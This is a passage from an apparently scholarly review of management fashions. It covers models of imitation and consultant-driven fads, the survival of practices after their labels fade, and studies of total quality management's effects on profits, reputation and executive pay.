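In both of these models, firms respond mainly to what others have adopted. In Strang and Macy's *In search of excellence* (2001), firms respond to their own performance and that of their peers. A firm that sees itself as failing copies its most successful peer. Strang and Macy call this adaptive emulation, and in their computer simulations it produced cascades of adoption even for worthless innovations.

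A simplified version shows how this can happen. Suppose that 10 of 100 firms use a worthless technique and that luck alone decides who does well. Each year half the users and half the non-users miss their targets, and those firms then adopt or drop the technique to match the year's top firm. In the first year, the top firm has a one in ten chance of being a user. If it is, 45 of the 90 non-users adopt the technique, bringing the total to 55. The next year's top firm is now more likely than not to be a user, and if it is, the total rises to about 77. If the top firm in a later year is not a user, half of the 77 drop the technique, and another such year leaves about 19.

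Nobody in this example behaves foolishly by ordinary business standards. The failing firms study only the winner's results and don't ask how many other users of the same technique did badly. The rule that leads firms to adopt the technique also leads them to abandon it, so abandonment needs no separate explanation. If the technique helped, its users would come first more often and its spread would depend less on luck.

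In *In search of the Èlite*, Strang and Still (2004) compared these assumptions with what managers on benchmarking teams, which study other firms' practices, reported about their own work. The reports supported much of the model. Managers said they searched because they had a problem, concentrated on performance and relied heavily on success stories. But they also paid close attention to prestigious firms, which need not be the best performers, so Strang and Still revised the model to have firms imitate a corporate elite. These are self-reports, and managers are more likely to say they were solving a problem than following a fashion.

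If adaptive emulation is right, the firms that adopt or abandon a technique should be those that have recently done badly, because successful firms have little reason to change. If firms instead abandon a technique to set themselves apart, the most admired should abandon it first, however well they are doing. Researchers could test the two explanations by comparing records of which firms adopted and abandoned a technique with those firms' earlier performance. If adoption were unrelated to earlier performance, adaptive emulation would be wrong.

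The model also assumes that firms hear about the winners. Someone has to write the success stories, and business publishers and consultants have reasons to choose some and leave out others. Firms can imitate winners without being persuaded, but in practice their imitation may depend on the same people who do the persuading.

### Consultants who copy one another

In *Coevolution in Management Fashion*, Strang, David and Akhlaghpour (2014) added consultants to the model and argued against the picture of them as "rhetorical wizards" who engineer waves of fashion. In their simulation, consultants and client firms both have limited information and copy their highest-performing peers.

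When good consultants offer a technique, their clients tend to do well, and other firms and consultants notice. Weaker consultants then crowd into the growing market, so the average client gets worse help and worse results, even though the technique has not changed. The good consultants move to less crowded techniques, where their clients do well again, and the next boom starts there.

Fads were robust in versions of the model where a client's results depended strongly on which consultant it hired. They were weaker under other conditions, which involved how easily consultants could move, how high firms set their targets, and how clients and consultants found each other. So even in a model built on imitation, consultants affect how faddish the market becomes. Strang and colleagues began by observing that cycles in management techniques had become more marked as consulting grew, which is hard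 to explain by imitation between firms alone.

Consulting on total quality management provides a partial test of the simulation. David and Strang (2006), in *When fashion is fleeting*, found that consultants during the boom tended to be generalists with weak links to the technical side of the practice. After the bust, specialists in quality control made up a growing share of those who remained. The arrival of generalists in a boom fits the simulation. The specialists are harder to reconcile with it, because in the simulation good consultants leave for other techniques, while these specialists stayed or came in after most of the demand had gone. The generalist firms may have been better consultants in other respects, but showing this would require a measure of consultant quality that does not depend on when they left.

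This model and the promoter view both allow the best consultants to leave a technique first, but for different reasons. If crowding is the cause, the departures should come as clients' results get worse. Promoters who care about being seen as ahead would leave a popular technique even while it was still working well.

### Status inside the firm

Brahm, Loch and Poblete (2025), in *Overshooting of (Useful) Cultural Practices*, looked at how a practice spreads among the employees of one firm and dropped the assumption that people can't tell what it achieves. Their running example is slide presentations replacing oral reports. Employees meet, see how their colleagues fare, and gradually move to whichever practice serves them better.

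Slides bring a gain in productivity, Π, at the cost of extra effort, e. They also bring status, s, in meetings with colleagues who don't use them. Each practice becomes less productive per person as more people use it, because later users need it less or are less skilled, and c measures how strong this dilution is. An employee who uses slides is therefore better off than one who does not by

Π − e + s + c × (share using oral reports − share using slides)

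People switch until this difference falls to zero or everyone has switched. In one of the article's examples, Π is 0.8, e is 0.6, s is 0.2 and c is 0.8, and switching stops when 75% of employees use slides. The firm gains nothing from its employees' status, and its output would be highest at about 56%. Without status, the share would settle at 62.5%, which is still too high because an employee who switches ignores the loss this imposes on everyone already using slides.

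The same forces make a practice more elaborate. An employee will refine it if the personal gain exceeds the effort. Once further refinement no longer helps the firm, that gain is s + c, so elaboration continues as long as s + c exceeds the effort of the next refinement. Brahm and colleagues give the example of IBM in the 1980s, where presentations often ran to more than 100 slides and typically opened with an organization chart showing the presenter's place in the hierarchy. As a practice becomes more elaborate, fewer people find it worth using, unless status is strong enough to keep everyone using it, which Brahm and colleagues call a runaway.

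They apply this to quality programmes. At General Electric under Jack Welch, employees earned "belts" in six sigma, a statistical method for reducing defects, and needed certification for promotion. The method spread from the factories to finance, marketing and research, where it fitted less well. They see the sequence from quality circles through total quality management to six sigma and lean production (a method for cutting waste) as one practice growing more sophisticated, and they say that writers on fads treat it as a series of unrelated waves.

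That reading is less secure than the mathematics. Brahm and colleagues do not measure sophistication, and they place lean before six sigma in one version of the sequence and after it in another. They infer that managers knew the methods did harm outside manufacturing because the methods involve so much measurement, but this does not show what any manager knew. They also overstate the contrast with fashion research, since Abrahamson and Eisenman's word counts had already shown successive techniques building on one another. The explanation would fail if each new programme proved simpler than the last, or if practices spread just as far where they brought no status.

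The model also doesn't produce a fall in adoption. Once a useful practice has settled at a given share, it stays there until someone introduces a more elaborate version, so the collapse of quality circles in large American companies would need some further cause. Paine (2023), in *Flavors of the Month*, proposes one that is also internal to the firm. He simulated 100 managers, each neutral towards a new process, championing it or disillusioned with it. The managers influence one another through contact. As more of them champion the process, the reward for doing so shrinks and the reward for finding the next one grows. The share of champions swung repeatedly between about 20% and more than 90%.

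Paine tuned his model's numbers to produce these cycles, so it shows that they are possible, not that they are common. His setting for managers' expectations is still informative. In the cyclical version, managers expect the next process to win over everyone they talk to, when in fact it wins over one in twenty. Lowering that expectation to three times the true rate stopped the cycles. Firms could check for such overoptimism by comparing what managers forecast for a new programme with what the last one delivered.

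### Where promotion and imitation predict different things

The most obvious test of this view is timing. If promoters drive a fashion, they have to publish before firms adopt it, whereas in a pure bandwagon the publicity can come afterwards. Quality circles don't settle the question, because articles about them and company programmes increased at the same time in the early 1980s.

Practices that nobody sells would be a better test. If imitation is enough, they should boom and collapse about as often as the ones consultants sell. If promoters make fashions, they should spread more slowly and last longer, since nobody gains by declaring them out of date. The comparison would have to be limited to practices that firms can see one another using, since firms can't imitate hidden ones.

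Imitation and promotion may also explain the spread of the same technique at different times. Abrahamson wrote in 1991 that the processes that spread efficient innovations may coexist with those that spread inefficient ones. A few firms might adopt a technique because it solves a problem, others might copy them, and consultants might then find a ready market for it. A researcher who studied only one of the later stages would see only imitation or only promotion.

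## The view that fashions teach, and that practices outlive their labels

Explanations based on promoters and imitation treat the fall of a technique as its end, but other researchers argue that this confuses the label with the practice. A firm may stop using a label because the technique failed, or because the useful part has become routine and no longer needs a name.

Suppose a factory starts quality circles in 1981. Workers in the circles find that most defects come from rushed changeovers between products, so operators and planners begin to meet every week to schedule them better. In 1985 the factory ends the circles but keeps the weekly meeting. A survey would count the firm as having abandoned quality circles, although they left it with a better way of working. If many firms did the same, the collapse of the label would be poor evidence of what companies gained from the circles.

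Abrahamson and Eisenman argued that the language of successive fashions accumulates into lasting changes in what managers read, think and do, though they measured only the language. *Taking Leadership Fashions Seriously* makes a similar case for popular ideas about leadership, which many scholars dismiss as dumbed down. It treats them as a way for individuals and groups to learn, partly because each fashion revises people's expectations of leaders, including moral and emotional ones.

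If firms learn from fashions, a firm that ran quality circles should have avoided repeating its mistakes, such as leaving out middle managers, in its next programme. A firm's sense that it has learned is not enough evidence, given the superstitious learning that Abrahamson and Fairchild saw in the quality-circle boom. Evidence from inside firms is scarce. Heusinkveld and Benders (2012) observed in *On sedimentation in management fashion* that researchers had paid little attention to the long-term effects of popular ideas on organizations.

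### One label, several contents

Benders and Van Veen (2001), in *What's in a fashion?*, defined management fashion differently from Abrahamson, as a temporary burst of talk and writing about a technique, together with the changes that organizations make in connection with it. Their definition doesn't require everyone to believe the same thing. This matters because a fashionable technique is somewhat ambiguous, so different users can interpret it differently. Benders and Van Veen call this interpretative viability.

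Writers have interpreted business process reengineering in conflicting ways. *From Reengineering to Process Management* (Holm Larsen and Bjørn-Andersen, 2001) quotes a definition from a 1994 work in which a company redesigns its most important processes from scratch, uses information technology in new ways, organizes and measures itself by process, and then keeps improving continuously. But according to Pruijt's *Multiple personalities*, the chief proponents of reengineering considered it very different from continuous improvement, while other writers saw no sharp distinction. Some saw it as a break with Taylorism, the division of work into small, closely supervised tasks, and others as its direct continuation. *Business process reengineering or socio-technical system design in new clothes?* (Vansina and Taillieu, 1994) raised the possibility that it was mainly a new name for an older approach,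 which designs the technology and the social side of work together.

Benders, van den Berg and van Bijsterveld (1998), in *Hitch‐hiking on a hype*, found that Dutch consultants worked closely with their clients to adapt reengineering. They dropped parts of the original concept and added ideas from others, but kept the label for commercial reasons. Clients got projects that suited them, and consultants could sell something that managers had already heard of.

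Benders later described the same behaviour in *Managementhypes zijn politiek* ("Management hypes are politics"), a 2007 interview in the Dutch accountancy magazine *Accountant*. He said managers are often drawn to a new concept because they can take it in several directions. He also said a word that mobilizes people in one setting can block them in another, so managers and consultants change the label while the content stays almost the same.

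Giroux (2006), in *‘It Was Such a Handy Term’*, studied a related property she called pragmatic ambiguity, meaning that a concept allows more than one course of action. An instruction to put the customer first has far more of it than an instruction to inspect every tenth part. Giroux compared how several authors explained quality management before and during the quality movement of the 1980s and 1990s, and found that their concepts became vaguer, more ambiguous and more general as the movement grew. She suggested a feedback loop in which a vaguer concept attracts more users, who make it vaguer still.

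Her texts show that vagueness and popularity rose together, but they can't easily show which caused the other. Quality methods also spread from factories to offices and services in these years, and a book that covers both a hospital and a car plant needs more general words. The texts would therefore have become vaguer as the methods became more popular, even if vagueness attracted nobody.

Firms that use the same label may also differ for reasons other than its looseness. Benassi (2023), in *Societal Institutions and Contradictions in the Workplace*, compares lean management in Germany, Italy and the United Kingdom, and uses national institutions and the balance of power at work to explain why firms treat employees differently. When a label allows many versions of a practice, local bargaining may decide which one a workplace gets.

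### How looseness wears a label out

The same looseness should eventually damage the label. Once consultants sell almost any reorganization as reengineering, a manager who hears the word learns little about what they are proposing. A consultancy that helped popularize the label can't stop rivals from using it for cheaper or worse work. Because every version has the same name, a botched round of layoffs at one company makes managers more skeptical of a careful redesign at another.

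Unlike the crowding in Strang and colleagues' simulation, where weaker consultants moved in but the technique stayed the same, this process also changes the technique's content. Researchers could separate the two explanations by checking whether results also got worse for clients who stayed with the same good consultants and the original method. If only the newer versions did badly, looseness would be the better explanation.

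It also becomes hard to tell whether the technique worked. One company might have redesigned its order handling from scratch, while another bought new software and called it reengineering. Averaging their results would not show how well either approach worked. Advocates and critics can then each dismiss the results they dislike by saying those projects were not real reengineering.

### What stays behind

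Researchers call it sedimentation when a practice survives inside organizations after its label has gone out of use. Holm Larsen and Bjørn-Andersen documented an early stage of it at Novo Nordisk, a Danish company that was then the world's largest producer of industrial enzymes. They followed its 2,900-employee enzyme business from January 1994 to March 1998, while it ran about 20 reengineering projects.

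Michael Hammer and James Champy, whose 1993 book popularized reengineering, held that new processes require new jobs and structures, which require new ways of managing and measuring people, which in turn change what employees value. On this view, reengineering is incomplete until all of these have changed. The enzyme business didn't go that far. It kept its functional structure, with departments organized by specialism, so nobody was in charge of a process from beginning to end. Instead it created a role called the Flowmaker, who helped a redesigned process run smoothly across departments and looked for further improvements.

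The most radical part of reengineering, rebuilding the company around its processes, was therefore missing. Someone still had the job of attending to how work passed between departments, and by the end Holm Larsen and Bjørn-Andersen were describing process management rather than reengineering. They considered this a valid alternative to a full process organization, and concluded that a firm has to go through the cycle of changes several times before it succeeds.

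The evidence is better than in most accounts of this kind because it includes project catalogues, steering-committee summaries and internal correspondence as well as interviews, so it doesn't depend only on what managers remembered. But the two researchers had roles in the unit they studied, and four years is a short time. Reengineering was still a familiar word in 1998. The case shows a practice moving away from its original prescription, but a later visit would be needed to find out whether the Flowmakers outlived the label.

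Heusinkveld and Benders asked management practitioners how they understood the remains of old fashions in their own organizations. The practitioners described several forms, which developed differently over time, so saying that a fashion "survived" or "disappeared" will often be too crude. Heusinkveld and Benders also noted that these remains can affect later attempts at change. They might do harm as well as good, since employees who sat through a bad quality programme will remember it when the next one arrives.

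### Ideas as viruses

In 2011, the Norwegian scholar Kjell Arne Røvik compared management ideas to viruses because he thought the comparison with fashion gave too little attention to what happens after an idea enters an organization. A virus may incubate before symptoms appear, and the host may have some immunity. The virus replicates and mutates, and it can become inactive without leaving the body. Røvik thought management ideas behave in similar ways, so an idea that appears to have gone may return when conditions suit it.

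*The viral trajectory of a management idea* applies this account to a Norwegian bank that adopted the balanced scorecard, which guides strategy by combining financial results with other measures, such as customer satisfaction. At first the idea was present in the bank but no one put it into practice. Managers then overcame the organization's resistance, and new routines and structures spread the scorecard through the bank. As it spread, it was used more for measurement than for strategy. The bank eventually stopped using it, though according to the study it may still lie dormant there.

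The comparison has an advantage over fashion theory here, because a print-media indicator would have misdated the bank's adoption and a survey would have missed the change from strategy to measurement. But dormancy is hard to test, because an outside observer may be unable to tell an idea that employees remember and could revive from one they have forgotten. Even if the scorecard came back, a consultant might have introduced it afresh. A claim of dormancy would need evidence from inside the bank, for example that the people who revived the scorecard had used it before and went back to the old templates.

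Comparing management ideas to viruses fits poorly with the hope that fashions teach, because a virus is usually bad for its host. The Danish article *Managementideer som en virus* accepts that not all ideas are benign and considers how organizations can maintain an immune system against them.

### How some fashions become institutions

A technique becomes an institution only when it is widely accepted, so survival inside one firm isn't enough. Perkmann and Spicer (2008), in *How are management fashions institutionalized?*, reviewed 26 articles on the adoption and spread of management practices and argued that a fashion lasts when people build supports for it outside the firms that adopt it. They divided this effort into three kinds.

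Political work, which wins allies and secures rules, helps explain why small-group work lasted in some countries and faded in the United States, the contrast that Cole had found. In Sweden, trade unions promoted small groups as being in their members' interest. In Japan, powerful employers' organizations backed them, and the Japanese Union of Scientists and Engineers led their development. The American Productivity Center could not win the support of the industrial members on its board.

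Technical work turns a vague idea into models, courses and standards that other people can use, such as ISO 9000, the international standard for quality management. Cultural work connects a practice to people's values and identities, often through a profession. A quality manager has a reason to defend quality management after magazines lose interest in it.

Perkmann and Spicer concluded that total quality management lasted because it received all three kinds of work. The "excellence" movement that followed Peters and Waterman's 1982 bestseller had famous advocates, but no profession or rigorous standard. Reengineering had little besides technical models. Perkmann and Spicer proposed that a fashion is more likely to last if people with different skills do several kinds of work to support it, and that work builds up over time. Nobody needs to coordinate this work. Toyota let other manufacturers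 see its factories, but consultants, academics and interest groups did most to spread lean production.

This account is more useful than the idea that practices simply settle in with time, because it names things a researcher could look for in advance. But the evidence so far is thin. The contrast depends on a few cases whose outcomes Perkmann and Spicer already knew, and they invited others to test their propositions directly. Causation may also run the other way. People write standards and found professional associations for techniques they expect to last, and they have more reason to expect this of a technique that reduces defects.

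A vague label helps a technique win its first users, but a technical standard lasts because it specifies fairly exactly what auditors should check. If both are true, the techniques that last should be those whose promoters start out vague and become precise before the label goes out of fashion. The history of total quality management is at least consistent with this order. The quality texts Giroux studied became vaguer during the boom, and consulting shifted towards technical specialists after the bust.

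### How long labels last

Abrahamson and colleagues tried to measure the survival of hundreds of techniques by estimating how a label's risk of disappearing changed with its age. They took 579 labels from the subject index of ABI Inform, which covered more than 2,000 publications in an average year, and recorded the first and last year between 1971 and 2012 in which an article appeared under each label. This gave them 17,717 yearly observations and 122 disappearances.

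Neither fashion alone nor institutions alone could account for the result. The risk rose until a label was about 18 years old and then fell. Converted into ratios, the estimates for five-year age bands look like this:

| Age of label | Risk of disappearing, compared with labels under 5 years old |
|---|---|
| Under 5 years | 1.0 |
| 5 to 10 years | 2.1 |
| 10 to 15 years | 2.4 |
| 15 to 20 years | 3.4 |
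| 20 to 25 years | 1.3 |
| 25 years and over | 1.2 |

Abrahamson and colleagues' explanation is that promoters act quickly against established techniques, while people are slow to take a technique for granted. The two forces balance at around 18 years, in what they call mid-life uncertainty.

They also give annual risks of 7.87% for labels under 12 years old, 14.00% for those aged 12 to 24, and 6.34% for older ones. An ordinary label can't have faced risks that high, because fewer than one in ten would then have reached age 24, and only about a fifth of the labels disappeared in the whole period. The figures are a baseline that leaves out the protection a label gets from having many articles, which was strong in the model. They are useful for comparing ages but not for forecasting a particular label's chances.

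The fall in risk after 18 years may occur because labels that were fragile from the start disappear first and leave the sturdier ones, even if no single label becomes safer with age. The early rise in risk is harder to explain this way, because this sorting can only lower the average. The evidence that labels become more vulnerable during their first two decades is therefore stronger than the evidence that they later become institutions.

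The result means that ten years of popularity does not guarantee another ten, and that a label more than 25 years old faces about the same risk as a new one. It would not help a manager much in choosing between two labels of the same age.

The largest difficulty is how the study defines survival. It counts a label as gone only when no articles appear under it, although the results held when the researchers raised the threshold to as many as five articles. By this measure, business process reengineering lasted 21 years, from 1992 to the end of the data. Perkmann and Spicer describe the same technique as a fashion that subsided after the 1990s. Both descriptions are accurate, since a few articles can keep appearing for decades after most firms have lost interest. Firms can also carry on with a practice after its label has vanished.

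### When "the practice survived" is evidence

Aksom (2022) takes the survival view furthest in *Reconciling conflicting predictions about transience and persistence of management concepts*. Aksom argues that most new concepts disappear without becoming popular, but those that do become popular then become institutionalized. In this view, the later drop in articles about them means only that the media have turned to the next fashion.

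The claim that practices outlive their labels is too strong as a general rule. In Castorina and Wood's survey, most of the large American companies that had adopted quality circles reported giving them up. Abrahamson and colleagues also cite a study of 25 techniques between 1993 and 2004, in which the number of articles correlated with the use that organizations reported in surveys. A firm that kept a practice under another name might report that it didn't use it, so the correlation doesn't rule out hidden survival. But the claim that practices survive this way needs evidence beyond press coverage. If rising coverage is taken to show that a technique is spreading, and falling coverage that it has become routine, no pattern of coverage could count against the theory.

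A search for surviving practices has to begin with a description of the practice that doesn't depend on its label. This is fairly easy for quality circles, because an observer can check whether a small group from one work area meets regularly to solve its own problems. A monthly briefing at which a supervisor talks and employees listen would not qualify. It is much harder for reengineering, because consultants used the name for so many different projects that almost any later improvement could pass as a survivor. A claim of survival means less when the label was loose, and this applies equally to an alignment research programme that continues under a new name.

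Comparing adopters with firms that never adopted the technique is just as important. Companies held meetings about quality before quality circles and redesigned their work before reengineering. If 40% of former adopters hold problem-solving meetings ten years later, and so do 40% of the firms that never had circles, the fashion had no lasting effect. Osterman's surveys, for example, can't show how much of the later spread of group problem-solving came from quality circles.

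A manager who spent heavily on a programme would rather say that it became part of how the company works than that it failed, and a consultant has the same reason to say so. Records made at the time, like those at Novo Nordisk, are therefore better evidence than interviews years later, as are jobs and budgets that still exist and forms that employees still use.

A practice may survive without doing any good. Perkmann and Spicer point out that organizations seek ISO 9000 certificates, although certification is voluntary and costly, because they want to belong to the community of certified firms. Such a firm may keep its quality procedures for decades for much the same reason that others once adopted quality circles, without ever checking whether the procedures reduce defects.

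## Did popularity follow results? The record of total quality management

Total quality management (TQM) followed quality circles as a leading fashion in American management, and researchers have studied it much more thoroughly than quality circles. Several measured its effect on company profits. Others recorded who adopted it, who sold it and how the business world regarded the firms that used it. Their work helps to test whether TQM's effect on profits explains why managers adopted it and later abandoned it.

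### What the technique asks of a firm

A quality circle involves one small group, while TQM involves every employee, at every level, in continually improving the quality of the organization's work. Jung and Lee (2016), in *Crossing the management fashion border*, describe a technical side and a human side. On the technical side, a firm uses statistics to control quality and gradually improves its work processes. On the human side, it trains its workers, organizes them in teams and lets the people closest to the work look for the causes of defects. For example, a company whose invoices often contain mistakes would have the clerks who write the invoices count the mistakes by type, trace the most common type to its cause, change the procedure and count again, instead of hiring more people to check the invoices.

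Three quality experts did the most to shape these ideas in America. Philip Crosby defined quality as meeting the requirements of the product and the customer, W. Edwards Deming as the continuous improvement of a stable system, and Joseph Juran as fitness for use. All three believed Japanese firms succeeded because of the firms' quality programmes and the way they managed people.

None of the three used the term "total quality management", according to *Have Total Quality Management, Business Process Re-Engineering and the Learning Organisation been Replaced…?*. The term probably replaced an older one, "total quality control", and scholars who compared definitions of the two found no apparent difference in meaning. From the start, promoters also disagreed about which practices the new name covered.

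### Rise, peak and fall

The quality movement has no clear starting date, but Kolesar, in *Partial Quality Management*, suggests a convenient if slightly arbitrary one, the broadcast of the NBC television documentary *If Japan Can, Why Can't We?* at the start of the 1980s. TQM itself took shape in the late 1980s. Jung and Lee report that large organizations, including the three big Detroit car makers, the Department of Defense and NASA, ran quality programmes and asked their suppliers to adopt them too. Some firms therefore took up quality methods to keep a customer, whether or not the methods were fashionable or effective.

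As these demands passed down the supply chain, buyers and suppliers needed common standards for judging a quality programme. In 1987 the US government created the Malcolm Baldrige National Quality Award, which provided these standards. Award winners such as Motorola and Xerox became models for other companies, and a variety of quality programmes converged into a recognizable form of TQM.

Applications for the award peaked in 1991, and attention in the business press peaked in 1992. Academic interest lasted longer. The Dublin researchers counted the peer-reviewed articles each year that mentioned TQM, or its rival business process reengineering, in two databases. These are some of their figures:

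| Year | TQM, EBSCO | TQM, Web of Science | Reengineering, EBSCO | Reengineering, Web of Science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 80 | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| 1992 | 153 | 128 | 2 | 0 |
| 1993 | 314 | 187 | 15 | 2 |
| 1995 | 293 | 251 | 40 | 43 |
| 1998 | 308 | 187 | 75 | 70 |
| 2000 | 265 | 149 | 29 | 45 |
| 2002 | 199 | 115 | 19 | 29 |

Interest in total quality management peaked in 1991 among award applicants, in 1992 among business journalists, and in 1993 or 1995 among academics, with a second high point in 1998 in one of the databases. The academic counts are a poor guide to what American firms were doing, because articles take a long time to write and publish and the counts are not limited to the United States. They do show that interest in total quality management declined much more slowly than interest in quality circles.

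Reengineering never received nearly as much attention as TQM in academic journals, but it was a large business. Andersen Consulting alone reported $700 million in worldwide sales of reengineering services in 1993. Advocates of reengineering declared TQM finished, while supporters of TQM predicted that reengineering would soon fail.

Criticism of TQM started near the height of its popularity. *Total Quality Management: Is It a Fad, Fashion, or Fit?* (2000) dates it to the early 1990s and lists the usual complaints. Critics claimed that TQM produced too little for its cost, gave companies an excuse to cut staff and management layers, and made them look inward. Managers also complained of high overheads, heavy workloads and slow decisions.

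### Did adopters perform better?

Hendricks and Singhal (1997), in *Does Implementing an Effective TQM Program Actually Improve Operating Performance?*, compared firms that had won quality awards, which they took as a sign of effective TQM, with a control sample. Over ten years, from six years before the award to three years after it, they found strong evidence that the winners did better on measures of operating income, the profit from a firm's ordinary business.

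This is good evidence that firms with excellent quality programmes prospered, but it leaves open whether the programmes were the cause. Judges may favour companies that are visibly doing well. If so, a window that opens six years before the award will contain a period of improvement, whatever its cause.

Studies of award winners also measure how well the best programmes work, and they provide little evidence about the typical one. Suppose that 100 firms adopt TQM. Twenty do it well and raise their operating income by 10%, while the other eighty see theirs fall by 2.5% because they spend money on ineffective training and meetings. A study of award winners would correctly find a gain of 10%, and a study of all 100 firms would correctly find an average effect of zero.

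Easton and Jarrell (1998), in *The Effects of Total Quality Management on Corporate Performance*, tried to separate serious programmes from nominal ones. *What Bandwagons Bring* (Staw and Epstein, 2000) describes the selection process. Easton and Jarrell reviewed information on more than 500 firms and approached 207 that seemed to have TQM. Seventeen turned out not to have it, and 14 declined to take part. Easton, a former senior examiner for the Baldrige award, interviewed a senior manager, usually the head of quality, at each of the remaining 176. The researchers then dropped 53 firms whose efforts they considered inadequate and another 15 that lacked financial data, leaving 108 firms that had begun TQM between 1981 and 1991.

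Of the 193 firms that Easton and Jarrell could judge, 70, or more than a third, had no real TQM programme by the standard of an experienced examiner, although annual reports, job titles or award records had suggested one. Reshef notes in *So, Is It Really TQM?* that researchers still debate what counts as TQM, and that Easton and Jarrell required a management system that substantially addressed the Baldrige criteria. A looser definition would count more firms as adopters.

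Easton and Jarrell compared each of the 108 firms with a benchmark for how it would have performed without TQM. Both accounting measures and stock returns improved, and the improvement was consistently stronger in firms with more advanced TQM systems. This pattern supports a causal reading, because chance alone would be unlikely to produce larger gains in firms with deeper programmes. But good management may explain both the deeper programmes and the better results. The screening may also have made TQM look more effective than it was. A firm that started TQM in 1986, saw no benefit and dropped it would probably have failed the interview, so the 108 may over-represent firms where it was going well.

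Powell (1995) found no significant overall link between TQM and performance. He concluded that features competitors can easily copy, such as quality training and benchmarking, brought little advantage, but that an open culture, empowered employees and committed executives could bring some.

Staw and Epstein's own study is the most detailed of the negative ones. They took 100 of the largest American industrial corporations and combined return on assets, return on equity and return on sales into a single index of performance for 1995. They used three measures of TQM. The first was whether a firm had carried it out, which they judged by whether it was among Easton and Jarrell's 108 companies, as 36 were. The other two were based on newspaper and magazine articles that linked a company to quality programmes, teams or employee empowerment. *Exposure* was the number of these articles relative to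 the size of the firm, and *focus* was their share of all the firm's coverage.

Most of the performance results were null, and one was negative. Each extra percentage point of focus in 1994 (3% of a company's coverage instead of 2%, for instance) was associated with a performance index 0.157 lower in 1995, about a sixth of a standard deviation. Staw and Epstein could not distinguish the relationship from zero when they looked at changes in performance over three, four and five years. The 36 TQM firms also did not improve significantly more than the others between 1991 and 1995.

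This last result is weaker evidence against TQM than it looks. The estimated improvement for the TQM firms was 0.159 on the index, with a standard error of 0.183. The data are compatible with anything from a loss of about 0.20 to a gain of about 0.52, which would be more than half a standard deviation. Staw and Epstein's study therefore does not contradict Easton and Jarrell's. Some of the 64 comparison firms probably had quality programmes as well, which would make any benefit harder to detect.

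A technique can also improve products without raising any firm's profits relative to its competitors'. If every car maker halves its defects, drivers get better cars but no manufacturer gains on the others. Staw and Epstein cite Cole's later judgement that quality programmes contributed to an unmistakable rise in the quality of American goods, and suggest that widespread adoption may have reduced the differences between firms. They also acknowledge that plant-level measures of defects or customer satisfaction might have given more favourable results than company-wide accounts.

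Together, these studies suggest that TQM was probably profitable for firms that did it thoroughly, but that merely being known for it had no reliable effect on profits. The average return for all firms that claimed to use it remains uncertain.

### Reputation and pay

TQM was associated with greater admiration for companies, whatever its effect on their profits. Staw and Epstein measured reputation using *Fortune* magazine's annual survey of the most admired companies, which is sent to about 11,000 executives, outside directors and financial analysts, who rate the firms in industries they know. The companies in the study scored 6.67 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.88.

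The 36 TQM firms gained 0.353 of a point more in reputation than the others between 1991 and 1995, after Staw and Epstein adjusted for size, profitability and earlier reputation. The standard error was 0.124, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Each point on the performance index was also associated with a gain of 0.240. TQM was therefore associated with about the same gain in reputation as a rise in profitability of one and a half standard deviations.

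Press coverage had an additional effect. A one-standard-deviation increase in exposure raised reputation by roughly 0.15 of a point over three, four or five years, and exposure still predicted reputation after Staw and Epstein allowed for whether a firm had implemented TQM. The results for focus were less robust. Staw and Epstein used one-sided tests, which count evidence only in the expected direction and are easier to pass. Under the usual two-sided test, the results for focus over four and five years would not be significant, though the four-year result would miss only narrowly.

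The respondents also rated firms linked to these techniques as more innovative and better managed, but not higher on financial soundness, use of assets or long-term investment value. They were thus not mistaken about the companies' finances. Perhaps they admired the firms for keeping up to date, as the promoter theory would predict of people who believe that a good manager uses the latest methods.

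They may also have been responding to real improvements, since people in the same industry can see better products and service even if these never show up in profits. Staw and Epstein's comparison of coverage with implementation can't rule this out, because they recorded implementation only as yes or no. Among firms that used TQM, those with the most coverage may have had the most advanced programmes, and Easton and Jarrell had found that it mattered how advanced a programme was.

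Companies that the press linked to popular techniques also paid their chief executives more, and raised their pay more over time, after allowing for size, profits and several features of the board. Staw and Epstein measured pay as salary and bonus, which averaged about $2.2 million in 1995. Company size strongly predicted this pay, but profits did not significantly predict it. They found no effect on long-term pay such as stock options, which they attribute to companies generally tying long-term pay to performance targets, leaving less room for the board's general confidence in its leader to influence it.

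They expected that boards might be following outsiders' opinions. But the link between press coverage and pay remained after they controlled for reputation, so directors seem to have rewarded the association with popular techniques directly. Ambitious, persuasive chief executives may also both launch fashionable programmes and negotiate higher pay, which controls for the size and composition of the board would not capture.

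Wang's *The Surprising Impact of Fashions in Information Technology* summarizes his similar 2010 study. From 1994 to 2003, he followed 109 large companies and eight computer-related innovations, including reengineering and systems for managing customer relations. The more often a company's name appeared in articles that mentioned an innovation then rising in popularity, the higher its score in *Fortune*'s survey the next year, even if it had not invested in the innovation at the time. Chief executives' pay could increase too.

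Wang's study matters because it covers different techniques and later years than Staw and Epstein's, yet finds effects in the same direction. The size of the effects is harder to accept. He estimated that 1% more articles raised a company's score by 0.52%. A firm with a score of 7 could gain about 0.36 of a point from 10% more articles, as much as Staw and Epstein found for carrying out an entire TQM programme. He also reports a gain of 0.66 of a point for each $1 million invested, on a scale from 1 to 10. At that rate, under $14 million would take a company from the bottom of the scale to the top, a small sum for a Fortune 500 firm. The estimate can hold at most over a narrow range of spending.

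### Early and late adopters

Westphal, Gulati and Shortell's *Customization Or Conformity?* (1997) combined survey and archival data on more than 2,700 American hospitals. It found that early adopters of TQM tended to fit it to their own needs, while later adopters were more likely to use the version that had become standard.

According to AcaWiki's summary of *Customization or conformity?*, the researchers expected contact between hospitals to have opposite effects on early and late adopters of TQM. An early adopter whose partners in a hospital alliance had also taken up TQM would depart further from the standard pattern, because it could learn from them how to adapt it. A late adopter with many such partners would follow the pattern more closely, because by then their example had become a norm. Hospitals that conformed would gain legitimacy, meaning acceptance by the outside bodies that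 judge them, but lose efficiency. The summary reports strong support for the framework.

According to Staw and Epstein, the measure of legitimacy included the ratings of a national accreditation organization, so hospitals had something concrete to gain by conforming. This reliance on accreditation limits how far the result applies to other industries, such as office furniture manufacturing, and Staw and Epstein chose a broad range of industrial companies for that reason.

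The hospital evidence, unlike the company studies, suggests how the average benefit of a new programme could fall as TQM spread, even though the technique itself had not changed. Early adopters may have tailored TQM while late ones copied it. Disappointment late in the boom would then be accurate about recent adopters but misleading about the first ones. The average benefit would also fall if a useful practice spread beyond the places where it helps, as in the model of slide presentations inside a firm. A simpler explanation is that hospitals that adopted late may have had weaker managers or less money, and would have been less efficient with any programme.

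### What firms said and what they did

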